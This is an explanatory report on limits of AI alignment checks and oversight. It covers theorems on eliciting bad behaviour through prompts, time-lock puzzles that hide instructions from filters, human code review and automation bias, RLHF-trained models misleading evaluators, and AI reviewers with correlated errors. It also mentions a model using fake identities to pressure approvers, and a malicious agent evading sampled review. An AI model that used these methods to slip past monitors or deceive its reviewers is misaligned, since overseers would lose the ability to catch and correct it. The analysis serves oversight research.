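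A checker may also return "unknown" instead of a verdict. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) describes three qualities that people want from a checker: it never approves an unsafe system, it approves every safe one, and it finishes in a reasonable time. No general checker can have all three. Engineers usually give up on approving every safe system. The compiler for the programming language Rust, for instance, rejects some safe programs in order to prevent a whole class of memory errors in ordinary Rust code.

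In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), the published version of their paper, Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build alignment into a system instead of trying to check an arbitrary one afterwards. Developers would start with a few components they have proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, so every system they built would come with a proof. The preprint also describes a simpler design, in which a judging program examines each output and replaces a bad one with a harmless default. The combined system can never release anything the judge rejects, so the difficulty is in writing the judge, which again requires an exact definition of harm.

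Rice's theorem is a weaker argument when applied to an ordinary language model, because the model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token and always stops. In principle, someone could run it on every possible input and judge each answer. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of just 100 tokens, which is too many to test. An agent runs its model in a loop that may never end, though Melo and colleagues point out that a developer can guarantee that it stops by limiting the number of steps.

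Gumbau Mezquita objects that this works for only one fixed system at a time. Exhaustive search can, in theory, check a single finite system, but no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems, and an AI that rewrites itself may turn into any of them. He also proves that if self-modification is unrestricted, no algorithm can determine whether a system that is safe now will be safe after its next change. He thinks a second AI supervising the first wouldn't help, because a supervisor able to check everything the first can do would itself need checking.

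The reply to Rice also applies here. The proof concerns unrestricted self-modification, and developers can impose restrictions. They could let a system adopt a change only if it comes with a proof of safety, or keep each new version out of use until they have examined it. They would lose some safe changes that nobody can prove safe, which Gumbau Mezquita counts as giving up generality, but the restrictions may still be worth that loss. He also says that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

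### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

Even a very rare bad habit may be easy to bring out. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The bad writer has a small weight α, so the probability of any text is

P(text) = α × P_bad(text) + (1 − α) × P_good(text).

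A prompt changes the weight on each writer, because its text is evidence of who is writing. If the prompt reads like the bad writer's work, the model becomes more likely to continue in that writer's style.

Suppose that α is 0.001 and that every sentence of the prompt is e times (about 2.72 times) likelier to come from the bad writer than from the good one. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad writer after n sentences are

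(0.001 ÷ 0.999) × eⁿ.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds in favour of the bad writer | Bad writer's share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 29% |
| 7 | 1.10 | 52% |
| 10 | 22 | 96% |

After seven sentences, the bad writer is the more likely of the two. If training makes that writer a thousand times rarer, reducing its weight to one in a million, the attacker needs only seven more sentences, because the odds of the bad writer grow exponentially with the prompt's length.

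The general theorem gives a prompt length that is always enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

Here β measures how strongly an average sentence by the bad writer points to that writer, and it equals 1 in the example. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 to +1, and ε is how far the model's average score may stay above the limit they assume for the bad writer. With an ε of 0.1, the formula gives about 11 sentences.

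The theorem extends to some common defences. If the developer places well-behaved text before the user's prompt, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to it. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as well-behaved text, so they also increase how much the attacker has to write. If the system writes many answers and releases the best, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers.

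Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Nobody can extract a "bad writer" from a real model, so they trained a copy to behave badly as a stand-in. They estimated that it would take about three sentences to make the original model behave badly, which was close to what they observed. They also found that β was about five times larger in the model trained with human feedback than in the one without that training. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. If it cut α from 10% to 0.001% and multiplied β by five, an attacker would still need only two or three sentences to make the odds even.

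The theorem assumes that the model contains a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the rest however long the text becomes. People often summarise the theorem as a proof that any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be brought out, but a small chance of a harmful sentence does not imply such a component. Training on insecure code seems to bring out a hostile character, which makes such a component plausible for some kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't show that every rare fault belongs to a character of this kind.

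The attack in the theorem also requires somebody to write the prompt. Ordinary users rarely write a long run of sentences that all favour the bad writer, so a model could be vulnerable in this sense and still do very little harm in normal use. An agent is more exposed because it reads web pages and messages that an attacker may have written. Developers can make the attack harder by limiting prompt length. A separate reviewer can also refuse to release any answer, an option the theorem doesn't cover because it applies to systems that must release their best attempt.

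### Filters outside the model

Many developers use a program called a filter as such a reviewer. It reads prompts or answers and blocks the harmful ones. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that for some models, no efficient filter can succeed. Their proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to solve.

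In one kind of puzzle, the creator multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n and picks a number r. The solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. With n = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the solution is 4. The creator has a shortcut because she knows that 33 is 3 × 11. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 32, but she can replace 32 with 12, its remainder after division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 2¹² also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. If t is in the billions and the primes are very large, the shortcut saves almost all the work, and cryptographers believe that nobody without the primes can avoid the squarings.

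The argument about prompts runs as follows:

1. A program that writes ordinary, innocent prompts chooses its words with the help of random numbers.
2. An attacker replaces those numbers with a puzzle that conceals a harmful instruction. The puzzle looks random to anyone who has not solved it, so the resulting prompt looks innocent.
3. The model works back from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
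4. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist too. Most cryptographers accept both assumptions. The result also assumes that innocent prompts vary greatly and that the filter is much weaker than the model. The last assumption is realistic, since companies use small filters to save time and money. A filter that rewrites prompts instead of blocking them may also fail if the hidden pattern survives the rewriting.

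A second theorem concerns filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. It assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the true measure of harm, which may take far more computation than either can perform. Ball and colleagues compare this measure to judging an output by its long-term effects in the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Given any ordinary model, they construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's answers are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers.

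They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that auditors should have access to its weights. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), went further and argued that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, so developers cannot use an untrusted model and rely on a separate program to decide what is acceptable. It applied this argument to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others to guard powerful agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world without pursuing goals. A guard much weaker than the agent would miss some attacks, and people could use an equally capable guard in place of the agent.

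The theorems prove that such models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. In the first, the model has a special routine for recovering the numbers and solving the puzzle. In the second, the researchers choose the measure of harm to fit the proof. The 2025 version describes the model's behaviour as contrived, but adds that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once looked equally artificial. One such weakness cost users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum more than $60 million in 2016.

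When people can recognise the harm, a filter on the answers can work even if a filter on the prompts has failed. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an answer filter is trivial to build in that case. The argument about intelligence and judgement also goes beyond the proofs. A guard as capable as the agent might be worth having if it is better at judging plans than at making them, and two systems with different weaknesses can be safer than either alone. The theorems do rule out relying entirely on a low-compute filter to stop a model or an attacker that is trying to get past it.

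### In-context learning and conflicting norms

A language model can learn a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. For example, given a few English sentences with their French translations, it can translate a new English sentence. Researchers call this in-context learning, and much of a model's usefulness depends on it. In *The Alignment Problem in Context*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2023) argues that the same ability makes models vulnerable to malicious prompts.

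Research on small networks suggests that in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt, works much like a brief round of training. Further training on as few as 100 harmful examples can undo a model's safety training, so a prompt might do the same for the length of a conversation. A developer who removed the ability to learn from prompts would also remove what makes the model worth using. Longer prompts make models more useful but also give attackers more room. On this view, the vulnerability is part of a trade-off with usefulness, and further work on the same methods will not remove it.

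Millière notes that most of the research behind this argument used simplified models. The inference also has a gap, because the ability to learn from instructions doesn't have to extend to every instruction. A person can learn a new job from a colleague without adopting the colleague's morals. Whether a model can be flexible about tasks and firm about norms is an empirical question.

Millière argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that training current models to be helpful, honest and harmless gives them separate dispositions but no way to weigh them against each other. When these norms conflict, he argues, the model's answer depends on whichever disposition the wording triggers most strongly. He calls this shallow alignment. An attacker can exploit it by describing a situation in which a refusal would seem unkind or unhelpful.

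People can stop and think. The philosopher W. D. Ross distinguished duties that carry some weight from the duty that remains after one has considered everything. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise to prevent a serious accident. Similarly, an employee who gets an urgent request for access to a protected system from someone claiming to be a colleague can ask what would happen if she refused, and whether there is a safer way to help.

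Con artists do fool people, especially those who are hurried, tired or upset. Millière replies that they succeed mainly when the victim fails to deliberate, and that training makes people better at recognising such conflicts. He found that models trained to reason before they answer did not reliably do the equivalent. DeepSeek's R1 sometimes noted a safety concern in its written reasoning but still gave the harmful answer. In a benchmark that used the most effective known techniques, 28% of attacks on OpenAI's o1 succeeded.

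Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. Millière thought deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules, was a promising start, and later results support him. For example, the advice experiment by Kutasov and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to apply reasoning about conflicting norms to its own conduct. It is weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because the test scenarios tempted the model but did not include an attacker adapting a prompt to defeat it.

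### Limits that people share

Underdetermination applies equally to people. For about two years, Jia Tan's record as a contributor to XZ Utils fitted both "helps the project" and "helps the project until he can publish a backdoor". Employers still trust new staff because few people have such a plan, but nobody knows how common the equivalent is among new language models. Unlike employers assessing an applicant, however, researchers can put a model in the same situation thousands of times and examine all its weights.

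No procedure can predict whether any given person will ever do harm, and societies manage without one. Hidden messages are also an old problem. A prison officer who reads inmates' letters will miss a message in a good enough code, but officers still read letters because most inmates don't have such a code.

An attacker using the methods that Wolf and Millière describe can keep starting new conversations with a model that remembers nothing of the earlier ones. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is over 99%. A person would become wary and warn her colleagues long before the 500th suspicious request. Developers can partly make up for the model's lack of memory by watching for repeated attempts and closing the accounts behind them.

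None of these arguments puts a lower limit on how often a model does harm in ordinary use. Underdetermination and Rice's theorem rule out certain kinds of certainty. The theorems on mixtures and on prompt filters concern what a skilled attacker could achieve, and Millière's second argument describes the weaknesses of particular training methods. A developer could accept all of these arguments and still reduce the rate of harm by a factor of a thousand.

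Großmann gathers many such results and concludes that alignment is not solvable, meaning that nobody can guarantee it across open-ended conditions. He grants that the computational results describe worst cases and that narrow problems may have solutions. He adds that people disagree about values, that values change, and that AI systems may themselves change them, so a model has no fixed target to meet. Judges and doctors have no fixed target either, yet people trust them without a guarantee or agreement on every value. If "solved" means guaranteed for all time, the alignment of people is also unsolved. Großmann's more practical concern is scale, since even very rare failures add up when a system handles enormous numbers of requests.

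A low risk of failure is less reassuring if something is searching for the worst case. A prompt that defeats every filter may almost never occur by chance, but an attacker who knows how to write one can send it every day, and a malicious model would look for harmful answers that pass every check. These theorems have little practical importance for a model that only makes mistakes by accident, but they describe gaps that a model could use if it made mistakes deliberately.

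## Supervision by people

A company that cannot prove a model safe can still have a person supervise it. The supervisor may approve each output or action before it takes effect, check a sample of the work afterwards, or watch the system with the authority to stop it. In each case, the supervisor needs time to look, enough competence to recognise harm, and the willingness to refuse.

Approval beforehand offers the most protection because it can stop a harmful act before it happens. It also causes the most delay, since all the work has to wait until someone has read it. The approver has to understand the work well enough to see what is wrong with it, and to say no even when her colleagues are impatient and the last hundred requests were fine. A model may add to the pressure, as Claude Mythos 5 did with its fake identities.

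A reviewer who samples finished work can spend longer on each item and call in a specialist. But any harm has already happened, so sampling suits mistakes that are reversible or likely to recur. Refusing approval is also harder at this stage, because the reviewer may have to tell her employer to withdraw a product that customers already use.

A person with the authority to interrupt an agent has less to read, but she has to stay alert through long periods when nothing goes wrong and then understand a problem in time to act. Some harms, such as the Hugging Face break-in, develop slowly enough for that, but an agent can delete a database and its backups before anyone can intervene.

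Even a person whose only job is to watch an automated system may not pay attention to it. In March 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who could have braked, had been looking at her phone.

### Code review after the arrival of agents

AI-written code is a good test case for supervision by people, because many software companies already required a colleague to approve each change and kept records of the approvals. The economists Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied such records from Jellyfish, a company that analyses the work of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so they could compare early adopters with firms that adopted later or not at all, which helps separate the effect of the agents from industry-wide changes.

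The November 2026 version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. The programmer Chris Woodruff sets out its main estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Measure | Change after a firm adopted AI coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Changes submitted for review | +35.7% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
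| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

In the August version of the study, which covered 718 firms, Chen and Stratton also found that a larger share of changes needed revision, so reviewers were not simply approving the extra code. Woodruff had argued earlier the same week that most teams approve changes without properly reviewing them, but he withdrew the claim when he read the November figures. He now describes review as a safeguard that works but is under heavy load.

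The evidence for that is encouraging but incomplete. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than others, as Woodruff notes. The study also has no data on outages. A steady number of bug reports could mean that reviewers caught the extra faults, or that nobody has found them yet.

*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after AI agents began contributing. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, and hurried review is poor protection against harmful changes. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without agents, so the agents were probably not the cause.

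A survey suggests that many people approve code they do not fully understand. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports the publisher LeadDev's 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits from evidence that people cannot keep up. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 82% said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand before merging it. But 58% said they understood the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones.

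The survey records opinions and Chen and Stratton measured activity, but their findings are compatible because reviewers can spend more time on AI-written code and still understand less of it.

Companies cannot solve this quickly by hiring. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, and new employees take time to gain that familiarity. Companies also have a strong incentive to weaken review. The two economists simulated the years to 2031 and estimated that software output would rise by 57.8% and then level off if review stayed at its present speed, but would rise by 341.4% if review sped up as much as coding. Woodruff points out that a company could speed up review honestly, with smaller changes and better tests, or just approve more code without reading it. Its approval times would look equally good either way.

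### Why plausible code is hard to judge

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand has to understand it first, because otherwise her change probably won't work. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that this requirement disappears when she reviews an AI-written change that has already passed the automatic tests. She then has to judge for herself whether she understands the change, and people are often bad at that.

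Spinellis, a software engineer, draws on two findings from psychology. People with little skill at a task tend to overestimate their performance, because judging it takes the same skill. This puts junior programmers at particular risk. People also overestimate how well they can explain a mechanism. Researchers showed this with everyday devices such as can openers and sewing machines, and Spinellis thinks it could apply equally to algorithms and software designs.

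Human programmers make mistakes for many reasons, such as a lapse of attention or a misunderstood requirement, and a colleague who thinks differently may notice them. A language model writes what is likely to come next, so its code tends to look right even when it is wrong, which makes mistakes harder to spot. Reviewers may then fall into automation bias, trusting the system too much and checking less themselves. They accept wrong suggestions and overlook problems the system did not mention, such as a missing test.

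This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias and fatigue among reviewers of AI-written code as subjects for future controlled studies.

### Experiments on automation bias

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

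| Radiologist's experience | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The study used no real AI product, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the figures may not apply to a hospital.

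Other experiments have found much less automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed incorrect advice from an AI decision aid in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. These results are reassuring about people's willingness to refuse advice, but an overseer who rejects good advice makes the system less useful. The experiment did not measure how often people overlook a problem that the system fails to flag.

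The differences between studies may come partly from how much the participants cared. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and wanted to finish quickly. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. The mammogram experiment shows that expertise does not always prevent the bias, and incentives probably matter too.

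The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. In most companies, a reviewer can approve a change with one click but has to explain a refusal, which encourages her to approve. An employer could reduce this imbalance by requiring a short reason for each approval too.

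Supervision by a person should at least lead to better decisions than the model would make alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5, a model from early 2023. They moved towards the model's guess less when it was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors. But the researchers found no evidence that people with the model's help were more accurate than the model alone. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw arguments for both possible answers did better when the model's guess was wrong.

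### Training on people's approval

Reviewers would have an even harder job if reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) taught models to persuade them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens.

The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using an automatic score in place of human approval. They had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests for a program, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. People then judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program.

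Training raised approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the training score, but barely improved correctness. In one version of the passage task, people accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. In programming, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The passage model learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers. The programming model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed the reviewers' own tests and were harder to read.

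Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found major faults in the training. The program cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the text the model received. The network that scored the answers received no passage, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

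Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the passage experiment with the full text and a newer model. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. This trade-off also did not appear when they restored the cuts and kept the newer model, but the model learned little in that run. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain the programming model. The same kind of cut affected roughly a third of the programming problems.

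The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training on human approval makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that such training gives models an incentive to mislead people, and say that training on users' reactions has led models in real products to do so. The incentive is probably strongest on tasks that a model cannot do and its graders cannot check, because a convincing false answer can then earn more approval than an honest attempt.

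### How much a person can check

Suppose an agent writes 5,000 lines of code and a reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, twice the pace of Fagan's inspectors. She needs

5,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 hours,

or more than two working days, for code that the agent may have written in an hour or two. If she keeps to Fagan's limit of two hours at a sitting, she needs nine sittings. One person cannot approve everything that even one busy agent writes unless the agent spends most of its time waiting.

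Sampling takes far less time. Suppose that the reviewer reads a random 5% of an agent's outputs and catches 80% of the bad ones she reads. Her chance of catching any particular bad output is

0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04,

or 4%. If the agent produces fifty bad outputs, her chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87,

or 87%.

This assumes that she has an independent 80% chance of recognising the fault each time she sees it. But if all the bad outputs share one fault, she may recognise it every time or never. If there is an 80% chance that she can recognise it, more bad outputs help less, because her chance of catching at least one can never exceed 80%.

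| Bad outputs | Chance of catching at least one, if each is a fresh chance | Chance if she always or never recognises the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 34% | 32% |
| 50 | 87% | 74% |
| 100 | 98% | 80% |

Random sampling will therefore soon catch an agent that habitually alters tests, but a malicious model that limits itself to one well-chosen act has a 96% chance of escaping notice. Reading half of all outputs instead of 5% would take ten times as much work and still catch that act only 40% of the time.

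### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal requirement for the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. The developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
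- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure

The article has a stricter rule for systems that use faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight of it to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act thus covers competence and the power to refuse, but sets no minimum time for considering a decision.

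None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Ordinary coding assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so most of the code review described above will still be left to companies after those dates.

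### Blame and high-stakes actions

Critics argue that such rules give an organisation someone to blame without making its system safer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

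Ben Green makes a related argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before relying on it.

The mammogram experiment supports the critics, since it tested trained people with full authority to ignore the advice. Code review supports them less, because many reviewers did respond to worse code by reading longer and asking for more revisions. Holding reviewers accountable for a change also gives them a reason to read it, but this works only if they have time to read it and their employer accepts their refusals. In the LeadDev survey, respondents considered a case in which one AI agent writes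 a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, without any person reading the code. Almost half (48%) held the person who requested the change accountable.

Green's test is easier to pass when people oversee only a few actions. Harjot Gill, the head of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the relevant part of the system should review changes to payments, access rules, databases and the interfaces that other programs rely on. Most low-risk changes at his company go out without human review. Gill has a product to sell, but he is right that reviewing fewer changes leaves people more time for each one.

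Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 20 could move money, delete data or change who has access. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of the 20 needs three hours and 20 minutes. If she catches 80% of the harmful actions she reviews, a harmful action among the 20 has a 20% chance of getting through. If she instead reviewed a random 5% of all the actions, she would have to read 500, and the same harmful action would have a 96% chance of getting through.

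Supervision then depends on choosing the right 20. Only 18% of the survey's respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage from a change could spread, and 68% said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. The agent should not make the choice either. Ordinary software can hold back any action that touches money, stored data or access rights until a person approves it, no matter how harmless the agent says it is.

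A malicious author can still look for a route that isn't on the list. The XZ Utils backdoor was in a data-compression tool, which a reviewer who reviewed only the login software would not have opened.

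## Review by other AI systems, and debate

Another AI system can read everything that people don't have time to read, including the thousands of low-risk actions an agent takes each day. The obvious objection is that if people can't trust the first model, they have little reason to trust a second one made the same way, and a third model monitoring the second would need monitoring too.

The objection holds for a reviewer that makes all the author's mistakes. It fails if the reviewer's errors differ from the author's, because the reviewer will catch some of what the author missed. It also fails if checking is easier than producing, because even a copy of the author may find faults it could not avoid making. Either condition makes the catch rate, c, greater than zero for honest mistakes. Malice is harder to deal with, since a copy of a malicious author might recognise a flaw and approve it anyway.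 In that case the reviewer's aims must also differ from the author's.

People can make some use of a reviewer they don't trust, because it can give evidence for its objections. If it names an input that crashes a program, anyone can check by running the program on that input. An approval comes with no such evidence, so the danger with a dishonest or careless reviewer is that it will fail to report a flaw.

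### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that chose among the wrong ones at random would agree a third of the time. Pairs of models agreed on wrong answers substantially more often when both were accurate, or when they came from the same developer or shared a base architecture.

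*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. People will probably defer to AI reviewers most when models' remaining faults are hardest for people to see, and by then the reviewers may be more likely to share those faults.

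A different type of reviewer does not necessarily help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading work against written criteria. The two kinds of judge tended to make mistakes in the same places, even when using each vendor's more expensive tier. Some of the overlap may come from the reference grades, since the people who supplied them sometimes disagreed.

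When two reviewers share an error, their agreement looks the same as it would if both were right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) exposed some errors without needing the right answers by pairing each claim with its opposite. A model that accepts both "the bridge opened in 1932" and "the bridge did not open in 1932" must be wrong about one of them. Simple classifiers that read the models' activations also shared errors, which were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

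Different models' errors are therefore far from independent, so adding model reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. The earlier calculation with a shared blind spot applies here. But the models don't make exactly the same errors, so a second model may still catch some that the first misses.

### Faults in code

The evidence on how well models check work, compared with producing it, is more encouraging. For *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) collected 3,500 programs that seven models had written for security-sensitive tasks. They used a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to look for inputs that would trigger a fault. More than half of the programs had at least one vulnerability, and the solver proved 1,055 of the findings.

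For a smaller set of 50 tasks, they gave 89 programs with proven vulnerabilities back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as vulnerable (79%), with rates ranging from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. Asking for secure code in the first place lowered the share of vulnerable programs only from 64.8% to 60.8%. The models evidently had knowledge that they used when reviewing but not when writing.

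Every program in this test was vulnerable, so it could not measure false alarms, and a model that flagged every program as vulnerable would have scored 100%. The instruction to look for security flaws also helped, as it did for the human reviewers Braz and colleagues studied.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on correct code as well as faulty code. They used 90 patches, or small code changes, that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the tests of a widely used benchmark, but after stricter tests and a recheck of every label, 55 were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could read the code and run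 their own tests, but had no internet access.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct patches rejected (low, medium, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 (67%) | 26 (47%) | 25 (45%) | 2, 2 and 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 (65%) | 33 (60%) | 27 (49%) | 2, 3 and 3 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 (78%) | 35 (64%) | 28 (51%) | 2, 7 and 4 |

Raising the effort helped more than using a stronger model. Going from low to high effort stopped 9 to 15 more wrong patches, depending on the model, while the best and worst models differed by only 3 at high effort. Opus improved little beyond medium effort. Haiku, the cheapest of the three, improved most, and its reviews cost less than a cent each at high effort, compared with about nine cents for Opus at medium.

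No setting was a strong safeguard, since even the best accepted 45% of the wrong patches. About 16.7% of the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests are wrong. If Opus reviewed these passing patches at high effort, 8.8% of those it accepted would still be wrong.

Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of these were the same. Together they would have stopped 34, whereas we would expect about 42 if their rejections were independent. Asking the same model again seems to add even less than adding a second one, because Opus did not change its verdict on any of the 20 patches it reviewed twice.

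These catch rates may be too pessimistic. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not require what the stricter test checks, so accepting the patch could be reasonable. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect in its comments but passed the patch anyway, so a person who read the comments would have learned of the defect. Of the 232 rejections, 216 were easy to check because they included a failing input or a command that showed the problem.

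AI reviewers also caught 85% to 91% of flaws that AI authors had planted deliberately, as Yang, Lee and colleagues found in *CyberDual* (2026).

### Reviews of scientific papers

Scientific papers rarely come with tests, so only an expert can judge whether a criticism is good. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to assess the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, along with new reviews by three AI agents. The agents were given the same manuscripts the referees had seen, with any code and supplementary files. The scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

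| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models made more false criticisms than the best referee, but their correct ones were more often important. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee was statistically significant. The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while referees had no limit. Kim and colleagues consider this a stricter bar for the models. They averaged the ratings paper by paper so that the difference in the number of criticisms would not distort the comparison.

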